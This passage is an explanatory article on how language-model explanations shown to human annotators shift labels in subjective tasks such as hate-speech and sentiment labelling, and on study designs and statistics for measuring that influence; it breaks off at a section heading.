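# How step-by-step model explanations affect human labels in subjective text classification, and how to measure the effect

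## Subjective labels and the explanations shown to annotators

Text annotators read pieces of text and assign each one a category, such as spam or not spam, hateful or not hateful, or positive, negative or neutral. Annotators, also called coders in the social sciences, may be crowdworkers paid by the item, trained students or professional moderators. Language models can now explain a label in fluent prose, and annotators increasingly see these explanations next to the text. Researchers want to know whether the explanations change the labels, and whether an annotator who changes a label has read the text better or just deferred to the model. This is hardest to determine in subjective classification, where competent readers can reasonably disagree about the category, so there is no answer key to check the new label against.

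### How a text gets its label

A project usually starts with a set of texts and a codebook, a document that defines the categories and gives examples. Several annotators label each text separately, and the project then combines their labels into one. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), for example, five crowdworkers labelled each quotation, and a label entered the "ground truth" if at least three of them had chosen it. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) took the tweets for *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* from HateXplain, a collection in which three people had marked each post as hateful, offensive or normal and the majority label was used.

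Developers use such labels to train classifiers and to test them on held-out texts. Platforms run the classifiers to decide which comments stay up. Social scientists label speeches or news stories and treat the counts as data. Annotators also choose the better of two replies, and developers train language models on those choices. If an explanation nudges annotators toward one reading of a text, it affects all of these uses.

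Competent readers can label the same text differently, partly because of the instructions they receive. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The group asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" barely agreed beyond chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. (Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa does the same for two annotators.) A second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and reached 0.78. A control group answered the question about criteria with only a short definition, and reached 0.15.

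The posts did not change between groups, so the high agreement came from the guidelines. Annotators with guidelines all applied the same written belief about hate speech, so their agreement does not show that they judged the posts more accurately. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation, and it is what a platform with a content policy needs. Researchers who want to know what people think need descriptive annotation, where annotators answer for themselves. If a model's reasoning makes annotators agree more, it may be working as an extra guideline that nobody reviewed or chose.

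Some of the differences are related to who the annotators are. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that non-Black annotators more often rate African American English as toxic, and that LGBTQ+ people and young adults more often rate random social media comments as toxic. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) warn that disagreement about hate speech may reflect systematic differences in opinion, which a majority vote removes from the labels.

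### Variation and error

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) coined the term human label variation for plausible differences between annotators' labels. These can arise because the text is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, people really disagree, or more than one category fits. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because disagreement implies that the competing views cannot all hold. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention or misread instructions.

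Labelling errors are distinct from genuine disagreement in principle, but telling them apart takes work. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful attempt. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, which is a less subjective task than judging hatefulness. They wrote a one-sentence reason for every label, 1,933 reasons in all. At least a month later they judged every reason, including their own, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still stood by their reasons.

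In one pair, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents according to the first sentence, and can cost as much as $5 according to the second. One annotator marked the second sentence as following from the first, but all the annotators, including that one, later rejected the label. Another marked a contradiction because the text gives the cost in cents, not dollars. That annotator also withdrew the label, but two others still found the reason acceptable. The study's rule classifies the contradiction label as an error, although a more lenient rule would have classified it as variation.

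Annotators stood by about 89% of their reasons, and even after they withdrew the rest, each pair kept an average of 1.5 different labels. That average is high by design, because the researchers chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. No language model was involved when annotators withdrew the other 11%, weeks after giving their reasons and after seeing what colleagues had written.

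Some annotators will also change a label on a second look even if they see nothing new. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, distinguish the label someone happens to give from that person's "primary label", the one they would give most often if they labeled the same item repeatedly.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports an analysis of two preference datasets, the kind of data used to train language models on human preferences. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

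### What annotators see

A step-by-step explanation, also called a chain-of-thought explanation, is model-written text that leads from features of an item to a label in stages. Annotators see these explanations in three forms. One invented message to a customer support desk can illustrate all three: "Wow, you actually fixed it this time." Annotators must label the message positive, negative or neutral, but the customer could be expressing relief or criticizing the support desk.

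**Reasoning produced before a label.** The model works through the text and then commits itself:

> "Wow" shows surprise. "Actually" and "this time" suggest that earlier repairs failed. But the customer confirms that the problem is gone and asks for nothing more. The relief outweighs the implied criticism, so the label is positive.

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before the final answer, and a product may show the trace in full or as a summary. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a moderation model that takes a written policy and a piece of content, produces a chain of thought and then gives a decision. A human moderator may see something shorter than the chain of thought. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests asking the model to decide and then justify the decision in a sentence or two, and recommends the model for review queues and moderation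 consoles.

A reasoning model may also be a poor guide to how far readers differ. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers against ordinary chat models built on the same base. Both had to predict what share of annotators would choose a label. On the most disputed items, the reasoning-trained models predicted better in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the ordinary models to think step by step generally improved their predictions. The study did not score the wording of the reasoning traces, so it gives only indirect reason to suspect that such traces make a contested text look more settled than it is.

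**A justification for a label fixed in advance.** Here somebody else picks the label and the model supplies the case for it. Told to explain why the support message is negative, a model might write:

> "Actually" shows that the customer did not expect the repair to work. "This time" refers to the earlier failures. "Wow" is therefore sarcastic, and the message is negative.

The same model, if told to explain why the text is positive, would call "wow" delighted and "fixed it" grateful. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to explain why a tweet was hateful and, separately, why the same tweet was not. Some of the prompts added "Let's think step-by-step." In one tweet, the writer told the reader to "maybe ban the nazis" before worrying about the writer's own tweets. Three people who saw it with no explanation rated its hatefulness 2, 2 and 4 out of 5. GPT-3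 produced a numbered argument that the tweet was hateful because it "downplays the seriousness of Nazis", and an equally orderly argument that it was not hateful because it only proposed banning them.

*Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls reasoning that follows the answer "reverse" and reasoning that precedes it "forward". An annotator often cannot tell from the text alone whether the model produced the answer or the reasoning first.

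**Reasoning shown with the label hidden.** The annotator gets the analysis and has to draw the conclusion:

> "Wow" shows surprise, which fits both pleasure and sarcasm. "Actually" suggests that the customer expected another failure. "This time" refers to earlier attempts. The message confirms the repair but contains no thanks.

*ReasonScaffold* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026) bases its annotation procedure on this form. Annotators first label every text alone. They then see the model's reasoning and examples it has written for each category, but never its label. They are told to revise their labels only if the model's explanation reveals a cue they overlooked or clarifies an unclear boundary between categories. The procedure is meant to make annotators reflect on the text rather than adopt the model's answer.

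Even when the label is hidden, annotators can still see which label the reasoning supports. The last sentence of the sample, about the missing thanks, suggests a negative label, and someone reading quickly could guess the label from that sentence alone.

### Why a label changes

Suppose an annotator marks the support message as positive, reads the case for negative, and switches. The annotator may have overlooked "this time" and now sees that it implies earlier failures, which is the kind of effect that designers of these systems hope for. The switch may instead be deference, in which the annotator finds the argument unconvincing but adopts the model's label on the assumption that the model is more likely to be right.

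Anchoring, by contrast, is insufficient adjustment away from a value or label seen first. An annotator who sees "negative" before forming a view may start from that label, look for reasons to change it, and stop looking too soon. An anchored annotator may sincerely regard the resulting judgement as their own, while someone who defers knows it came from the model. Anchoring pulls annotators toward the model's label when it is on the screen from the start, but it would tend to hold them to their own first label when they label alone before seeing any model output.

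Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava hide the label partly to reduce anchoring and overreliance, but concede that this does not remove every kind of influence.

All of these appear in a spreadsheet as the same change from "positive" to "negative", and so does a change of mind that would have happened anyway. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to build comparisons into the study, such as a group that looks at the text again without an explanation.

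An explanation can help an annotator notice a cue that is in the text, but it can also lead them to read sarcasm into a sincere customer's message. Someone could check a claim about a sum or a date, but a claim about the customer's tone in "Wow, you actually fixed it this time" is harder to check because the tone is what annotators disagree about.

### Coherence, faithfulness and accuracy

Perceived coherence is how well the parts of an explanation seem to its reader to fit together, whether or not its label is right. The closest quality that Wang and colleagues asked people to rate is "soundness", meaning that an explanation seems valid and logical. People rated persuasiveness separately, which makes sense because an orderly argument can still fail to persuade its reader.

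Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct.

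Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings can never establish faithfulness, because people who already understood how the model works would not need the explanation. They also argue that better human performance with explanations does not establish it. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to how the system reached its answers.

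The difference between coherence and faithfulness is clearest when the label was fixed in advance. GPT-3 did not choose the label "hateful" for the tweet about Nazis, so no explanation based on the tweet's features, even a coherent one, could be a true account of how GPT-3 reached it. Reasoning written before a label could be faithful, but measuring whether it is remains an open problem, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), because researchers can only test for faithfulness indirectly and their tests rest on different assumptions.

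Accuracy is the most misleading of these words for subjective texts. It nearly always means agreement with a majority vote or with the label stored in a benchmark, a standard test set. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) shows how much accuracy depends on the choice of labels, even for physical terrain. A model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types scored 74%. The investigators then regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader classes, and a newly trained model scored 92%. Which set of labels is correct depends on what the map is for.

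The gap can be wider for contested language. On a well-known task of detecting toxic comments, models had reached a ROC AUC of 0.95. ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Gordon and colleagues re-scored the task using the estimated stable opinions of individual annotators instead of the single aggregated label. Even a perfect predictor of the aggregated labels could then reach only 0.73. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a smaller effect of the same kind. Language models agreed more closely with the majority label of three coders than with the individual coders, by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. The texts and the models' answers were the same in both comparisons.

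In a study of explanations, scoring annotators against the majority label can make the same amount of influence look like a gain or a loss in accuracy. Suppose five annotators label the support message, and three choose positive and two choose negative. If the original majority label, positive, is treated as correct throughout, the group starts at 60% accuracy. If one of the two dissenters reads an explanation that favours positive and switches, accuracy rises to 80%, although reading the message as a dig is as defensible as it was before. If the explanation instead favours negative and one of the other three switches, accuracy falls to 40%.

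## How to measure whether an explanation changed a label

An explanation's influence is the difference between the labels annotators give after reading it and the labels they would have given without it. A majority vote doesn't measure this difference. An annotator can label a text for the first time only once, so researchers have to estimate the missing labels from other annotators' labels or from the same annotators' earlier answers.

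### Study designs

In a between-groups design, one group of annotators labels texts with the explanation and another labels the same texts without it. Researchers assign people to the groups at random because annotators with different backgrounds might label differently regardless of the explanation. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one moral scenario with one model judgement and one explanation, so no earlier explanation could affect their answer.

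This design resembles workplaces where annotators see the explanation from the start, but it compares only totals. If an explanation persuades 30 annotators to call a text negative and provokes 30 others to call it positive, the group that saw the explanation will look the same as the group that didn't.

A two-pass design tracks each annotator's decisions before and after advice. Annotators label alone, then see the model's output and may revise. Psychologists who study advice call this a judge-advisor system. Of the 22 papers on AI advice reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this design in at least one experiment. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that the unaided first decision is essential. Without it, a researcher cannot tell whether the advice convinced someone or the person already agreed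 with it.

In a two-pass study, an annotator's first label also influences the second. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* says people give advice too little weight because they anchor on their own first estimate and because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Because of the anchoring, a two-pass study probably understates how much the same explanation would affect an annotator who had not yet committed to a label. An explanation may also sway people more than a label alone simply because it gives them the adviser's reasons, even if those reasons are poor.

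A more serious problem with a plain two-pass study is that annotators would have changed some labels anyway, so not every change is an effect of the explanation. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored texts for subjectivity and later scored some of them again. Scores changed even on texts where the annotators had been within 3 points of each other, though most of these changes were of 25 points or less.

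A control group that relabels without seeing anything new shows how often labels change without an explanation. Its members need the same delay, second look at the text and invitation to revise as the group that sees explanations. Researchers can seldom take this rate from earlier work, because language-processing studies rarely report how consistently one annotator labels the same item twice, as a systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (2023) found. That consistency matters most for subjective texts, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), because annotators can disagree with one another about such texts and still be consistent with themselves.

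### Counting changed labels

Suppose annotators give 1,000 labels, each either positive or negative. On the first pass, 600 match the model's label and 400 do not. After reading the explanations, the annotators switch 100 of the 400 to match the model and 20 of the 600 away from it. A control group starts from the same split, relabels without help, and switches 40 labels each way.

Let *N* be the number of labels, *M* the number that initially match the model's and *D* the number that initially differ. Let *t* be the number that then switch toward the model's label and *a* the number that switch away from it.

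| Measure | Formula | With explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision rate | (*t* + *a*) / *N* | 12% | 8% |
| Switch rate toward the model | *t* / *D* | 25% | 10% |
| Switch rate away from the model | *a* / *M* | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Net shift in agreement with the model | (*t* − *a*) / *N* | 8 points | 0 points |

The revision rate is the share of all labels that changed. Each switch rate covers one direction of change and is the share of labels that moved in that direction, out of those that could have. The net shift is the change in the share of labels that match the model's, here from 60% to 68%.

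The explanation group changed only four more labels per hundred than the control group, but its changes mostly moved toward the model's label. In the control group, 40 changes were toward the model's label and 40 were away from it. In the explanation group, 100 were toward it and 20 were away. The explanations therefore also seem to have kept some people from moving away from the model's label. That is a form of influence, but it lowers the revision rate.

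In an extreme case, the revision rate would not reveal the explanations' influence at all. If 80 of the 1,000 labels had switched toward the model's label and none away from it, the revision rate would be 8%, the same as in the control group, but agreement with the model would have risen by 8 percentage points. Explanations that only confused people might instead produce 60 switches in each direction, which would make the revision rate 12% but leave overall agreement with the model unchanged.

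The net shift must also be compared with that of a control group. If every label had an 8% chance of flipping on a second look, 32 of the 400 labels that disagreed with the model would move toward it and 48 of the 600 that agreed would move away, for a net shift of −1.6 points even if the explanation had no influence. To estimate the explanation's effect, subtract the control group's net shift from that of the group that saw the explanation.

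The direction of a label change must be defined as toward or away from the model's label for that text. Changes from positive to negative can equal changes from negative to positive even if the model influenced people's labels, because it may favour positive for some texts and negative for others. With three or more categories, the revision rate also includes changes that neither reach nor leave the model's label, such as from neutral to positive when the model's label is negative.

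Papers name and define these measures inconsistently. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) used how often people revised their predictions to match a model's as a behavioural measure of trust. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls such a measure the switch fraction and divides the number of switches by the number of initial disagreements. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the same calculation but calls it the switch rate. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch fraction in their main text as the share of decisions that people change after seeing advice, but the formula in their appendix divides by initial disagreements only. In the example, the switch fraction is 12% by their description and 25% by their formula.

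Some studies instead report how often the final answer agrees with the model. That figure would be 68% here, but 580 of the 680 labels that agree did so from the beginning. For this reason, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) treats switching as the stricter measure.

Studies pay less attention to annotators who switch away from the model's label. In the same 2020 study, the software made a participant's answer final whenever it matched the model's. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) withheld advice in those cases, after a pilot in which none of ten students abandoned an answer that the advice confirmed. That is reasonable when the advice is only a recommendation, but an explanation can support an annotator's own label so poorly that the annotator abandons that label, and neither procedure could detect this. Withholding confirmations would also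 make it impossible to hide the model's label when there are only two categories, because annotators would see an explanation only when the model disagreed with them.

### Ratings and the weight of advice

When annotators rate a text on a scale, a change has a size as well as a direction. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the adviser's answer that a person covers:

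> weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Yaniv (2004) used this measure in *Receiving Other People's Advice*. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, saw another student's estimate for each, and answered again. In Yaniv's sample question, the respondent first dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905, and the adviser says 1830. If the respondent then changes the answer to 1885, it has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.27. The average weight in the experiment was also 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students gave the advice an average weight below 0.5.

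Some researchers calculate the ratio from absolute distances, as *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* does. This is risky for contested texts. Suppose an annotator rates a tweet 2 out of 5 for hatefulness, reads a model's argument for a 4, finds it absurd and lowers the rating to 1. The signed formula gives −0.5, but absolute distances give +0.5, the same as if the annotator had moved halfway toward the model's rating.

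The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the two are close. The two are often close on a five-point scale. If an annotator starts at 3 and sees a 4, the ratio can only be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2.

Studies also differ in how they handle extreme weights. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* moved weights below 0 or above 1 to the nearer limit, which affected 2.67% of observations, while *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* discarded weights above 2 or below −1. Moving negative weights up to 0 hides the cases in which an explanation backfired, so a study of hatefulness or moral acceptability should report those cases separately.

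An average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved a little or that three people in ten adopted the model's rating outright. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), which includes a task on sarcasm, therefore measures separately whether people changed their answer and how far they moved if they did. Yaniv found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first opinion, so a comparison of two explanations is fair only if the model ratings they accompany are about equally far from the annotators' first ratings.

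The weight of advice also requires the model to give a number, and an explanation shown without a rating has none. The steering effect avoids this problem. It is the difference in labels for the same text when the explanation argues for one label and when it argues for another:

> steering effect = share choosing "negative" after the case for negative − share choosing "negative" after the case for positive

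If 52% of people who see a case for negative choose negative, and 30% of people who see a case for positive do, the steering effect is 22 points. Researchers can calculate this without an answer key or labels collected before the explanation. To measure how far each explanation moved people from their unaided judgement, they also need a group that sees no explanation. If 40% of that group choose negative, the case for negative raised the share by 12 points and the case for positive lowered it by 10.

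### Agreement between annotators

Explanations may also narrow or widen the range of labels a text receives. For ratings, researchers can compare the standard deviation across annotators before and after. For categories, one simple measure of spread is

> spread = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … )

where each *p* is the share of annotators choosing a category. This is the chance that two labels drawn at random, with replacement, will differ. Researchers should calculate the change for each text and then average, because pooled totals can stay the same while individual texts become unanimous.

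The five annotators split three to two over the support message, which gives a spread of 0.48. If one of the two dissenters joins the majority, the spread falls to 0.32. If one of the majority joins the dissenters instead, the split becomes two to three and the spread stays at 0.48. One annotator changes a label in each case, but the spread changes only in the first, where agreement increases.

Kappa has the same limitation, because it compares annotators with each other and doesn't take the model's label into account. It can rise because an explanation clarified the text, because everyone deferred to the model, or even because annotators took a second look with no explanation. In the Estonian study, two annotators' second scores correlated at 0.678, which was higher than the correlation between either annotator's own first and second scores. Part of the rise in agreement between annotators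 was expected, since the researchers had deliberately included texts on which the first scores were far apart, and large gaps tend to shrink on any repeat.

Kappa can also change greatly when a single label changes. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of 100 posts, of which one is hateful. One annotator finds it and the other labels every post as not hateful, so they agree on 99 posts, yet their kappa is 0. If the second annotator changed the label on the hateful post to hateful, kappa would rise to 1, so kappa and the revision rate have to be read together.

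As with the hate-speech guidelines, agreement can rise without the labels improving, because two annotators who pick up the same misreading from an explanation will still agree.

### Separating the label from the reasoning

A model's output usually contains both a label and an argument for it. To find out which one influences annotators, a researcher can run a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the features being varied. Each text appears with one of three label options (none, "positive" or "negative") and one of three argument options (none, for positive or for negative), which makes nine versions. The same model writes both arguments, at the same length and in the same tone, and the researcher assigns the versions to annotators at random.

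The percentages below are invented. They give the share of annotators who choose negative in each version.

| | Label hidden | "Positive" shown | "Negative" shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 40% | 32% | 50% |
| Case for positive | 30% | 27% | 39% |
| Case for negative | 52% | 43% | 57% |

When only the label is shown, switching it from positive to negative moves the result by 18 points. When only the reasoning is shown, switching its direction moves the result by 22 points. When both are shown and agree, switching both moves the result by 30 points, so the reasoning adds 12 points to the effect of the label alone.

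The separate effects of showing the label and showing the reasoning sum to 40 points, but showing both has an effect of 30. People who read the reasoning may guess the hidden label, so showing it tells them little. Another possibility is that the same easily swayed annotators respond to either one alone.

The versions in which the label and reasoning conflict test which has more influence. Reasoning for negative under the label "positive" yields 43%, and the opposite mismatch yields 39%, so the reasoning is slightly stronger in this example. These versions are the most artificial part of the experiment, and an annotator may take the mismatch for a malfunction and ignore both the label and the reasoning. Researchers should therefore not average them with the other versions.

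Some experiments on moral questions have used parts of this scheme. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) compares advice that includes reasons with advice that gives only a verdict. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separately varies whether an AI adviser's decision and its reasoning match the participant's own, but it measures which adviser people select, not whether they change their answer.

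An explanation can reveal the model's label even when the label itself is hidden. The second experiment in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* used a bar chart to explain a model's income predictions. The researchers left out the condition with the prediction hidden, because participants could have worked out the prediction by comparing the total lengths of the orange and blue bars.

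Researchers can measure how much a prose explanation reveals by asking a separate group of readers to guess the model's label from the reasoning alone. If they are nearly always right, the "hidden" condition barely hides the label. Showing some annotators a neutral paraphrase of the text, about as long as the explanation, also helps, because any change in that group comes from the extra reading and attention rather than from an argument.

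### Anchoring, deference and learning

The factorial experiment shows which material changed the labels, but not the mental process behind the change. Annotators might anchor on a displayed label or defer to it. Reasoning might teach them something about the text, or impress them enough that they defer to its author.

Collins (2025) argues in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that researchers often diagnose a bias when people are simply using information. Collins criticizes an experiment in which Rastogi and colleagues told participants that a model was 85% accurate at predicting whether students would pass a class. The training examples supported this claim. In the main task, the experimenters reversed some of the predictions, which left the model 58% accurate. Participants who had less time were more likely to follow the reversed predictions.

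Collins argues that participants had good reason to follow a model with that record, and that the stated accuracy should count as a Bayesian prior, a starting belief that people update with evidence. The experiment recorded only whether people disagreed with the model, so it could not show whether they were adjusting from an anchor or deferring unless they saw a reason not to.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* uses a simple averaging rule in which a person who believes the advice is *r* times as precise as their own estimate gives it a weight of *r* / (1 + *r*). If they think the two are equally precise, the weight is 0.5. Yaniv's average weight of 0.27 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.37, as though students thought their peers were just over a third as precise as themselves. By this standard, moving toward advice is evidence of bias only if the weight doesn't match the adviser's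 reliability.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's choices with those of a benchmark decision-maker who follows either the human or the AI, whichever has the better expected score. This benchmark can't be used for contested texts because nobody can score the answers.

Collins's objection applies to some labelling tasks more than others. Annotators who have to apply a platform's policy may reasonably follow a model they believe is usually right about the policy. If the question is "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", the model's record is a much weaker reason to change the answer, because annotators are the authority on their own feelings.

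To isolate anchoring, a researcher can show annotators a label they know to be uninformative. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, which Collins describes, a rigged wheel stopped at 10 or 65 before people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. In a labelling study, the researcher could tell annotators that a coin toss chose the label on the screen. If their labels still move toward it, deference to a model can't be the reason.

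Deference depends on the apparent source of a label and its explanation. To test for it, researchers can keep the label and reasoning identical and attribute them to a leading model, an outdated one or another crowdworker. If the attribution changes annotators' labels, they are responding partly to the source. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* swapped the answers on some trials, so that participants saw the adviser's answer presented as their own and their own presented as advice. A participant who still favours the answer marked "yours" is responding to its supposed origin. Annotators who defer should also keep following a label when the researcher replaces the reasons for it with irrelevant ones.

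If annotators are learning from the reasoning, its content should affect their labels. Researchers can test this by deleting a step, such as the point about "this time" in the case for calling the support message negative, and checking whether fewer people switch. A stronger test is to have annotators later label new messages that have similar cues but no explanation. Those who learned to notice the cue should label these messages differently from a control group, while those who merely deferred should not. This test can show that annotators adopted a way of reading, but not that the reading is better, since people who learned to see sarcasm everywhere would also pass.

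On tasks with an answer key there is a more direct check, because learning should help people more when the advice is right than when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues define two rates for this purpose:

> relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

> relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

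In one study, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%. Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers conclude that participants were not simply relying on the model more.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because a significant rise in one rate and an insignificant fall in the other do not show that the explanations worked selectively. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested the difference directly and found that the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice (*p* = .404). The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Signal detection theory offers a more formal version of this test.

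For subjective texts, the closest substitute for comparing right and wrong advice is comparing explanations with sound and unsound arguments. Independent readers can check whether the words and implications an explanation cites are in the text. The researcher can then compare how often sound and unsound explanations change a label.

Recording what annotators use also helps. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported relying more on the system were more likely to follow its advice (*r* = .425) and somewhat more likely to use its explanations (*r* = .26). People who used the evidence reported relying on the system less. An annotator who follows the label without looking at anything else is probably deferring to the system, though opening the evidence does not prove that someone learned from it.

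### Order, compliance and variation

Annotators who read fifty explanations may learn the model's conventions and apply them to the fifty-first text, even if it has no explanation. Random ordering spreads this effect across conditions but does not remove it, which is why Park and colleagues gave each person only one scenario.

The order of questions also matters. Park and colleagues always asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error before asking whether they agreed with the judgement. This fixed order keeps conditions comparable, but the question about errors may have made all participants more critical than ordinary readers. Reversing the order for half the participants would show how large this effect is.

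Participants also try to work out what the experimenter wants. Showing people their own label next to a new argument and asking whether they want to revise it suggests that some of them should. Instructions can also discourage revision. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava told annotators to revise only for specific reasons, so a low revision rate in their study may partly reflect obedience to that instruction. They didn't tell annotators about the second pass until the first was over, which stopped annotators from postponing hard cases. A control group that received the same instruction without the reasoning would show how much the instruction alone reduced revisions.

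Finally, 1,000 labels carry less information than 1,000 independent ones would, because labels from the same annotator or of the same text are correlated. If 20 annotators label 50 texts each, a few compliant annotators could account for most of the 100 switches toward the model, or a few explanations could persuade nearly everyone who read them. When each annotator gives *m* labels with a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of an average grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 50 labels each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and the 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. Correlation between labels of the same text reduces that number further.

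Mixed-effects models deal with both sources of correlation. For annotator *i* and text *j*, a suitable model is

> log-odds of choosing the model's label = *b* + *aᵢ* + *tⱼ* + (*e* + *uᵢ* + *vⱼ*) × *X*

where *X* is 1 if the annotator saw the explanation and 0 otherwise. The terms *aᵢ* and *tⱼ* allow annotators and texts to differ from the start, *e* is the average effect of an explanation, and *uᵢ* and *vⱼ* let that effect vary between people and between texts. Analyses that omit *uᵢ* and *vⱼ* tend to be overconfident about whether the result would hold for new annotators and new texts.

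Estimating *uᵢ* requires several labels from each person both with and without explanations, so a design that gives each person one scenario cannot do it. Measuring the variation between people is worth the extra labels. If the 100 switches came mostly from annotators whose group tends to be outvoted, the explanations would have removed a minority reading from the dataset, and an average net shift of 8 points would not show this.

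## Experiments that suggest a label without giving reasons

In several experiments, annotators saw a model's label but no argument for it. The results are the baseline for studies of explanations, because the effect of the reasoning is only what it adds to the effect of the label.

### Suggested themes

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers (350 in the published abstract). They read excerpts from recorded conversations and ticked every theme that applied. In 200 excerpts, New Yorkers discussed COVID-19 and vaccines, and the codebook had 20 themes, such as "Family & Friends" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Another 200 came from conversations before Boston's 2021 mayoral election, with a codebook of 41 themes. Five workers annotated each excerpt.

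The suggestions came from OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B. A control group saw none. Other groups saw either a line under the excerpt beginning "Suggested tags:", the same line beginning "Suggested tags from AI:", or the suggested themes highlighted in colour among the answer options. The instructions said that workers "may use" the suggestions. The researchers tried all three displays with GPT-4 on the New York excerpts. For Llama, and for the Boston excerpts, they used only the plain line of text.

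The main measure was the share of the model's suggested themes that annotators also applied. These are the figures for GPT-4 in New York, with ranges covering the three displays:

| Annotators who applied the suggested theme | No suggestions shown | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting produced the 38% figure. Naming AI as the source changed the majority figure by at most six points, though workers may have guessed the source without being told or trusted the researchers who passed on the suggestions. Workers followed Llama's suggestions less often, with a majority applying 65% of them.

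A majority vote can magnify changes in individual labeling. Suppose each of five annotators independently applies a suggested theme 45% of the time. At least three of them will then apply it 41% of the time. If the individual rate rises to 70%, the majority rate rises to 84%, so a 25-point increase in the individual rate produces a 43-point increase in the majority rate. Real annotators are less uniform (without suggestions, unanimity was 8%, compared with 2% in this example), but the typical worker probably moved less than the first row of the table implies.

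The suggestions did not save time. Workers averaged 54 seconds per New York excerpt without suggestions, 66 with highlighting, 78 or 79 with GPT-4's suggestions as text and 91 with Llama's. But the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful each set of suggestions was, so it is unclear whether the suggestions themselves slowed workers down.

Workers who saw suggestions on the New York excerpts felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task and the community better. The comprehension checks provided no evidence that they did, since workers failed 11.6% of them overall, with no significant difference between conditions. But the researchers had built the checks from excerpts on which nearly everyone in a pretest agreed. Checks this easy can catch workers who have stopped reading, but can't show whether suggestions made people read contested excerpts better or worse.

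### How suggestions inflate the model's own score

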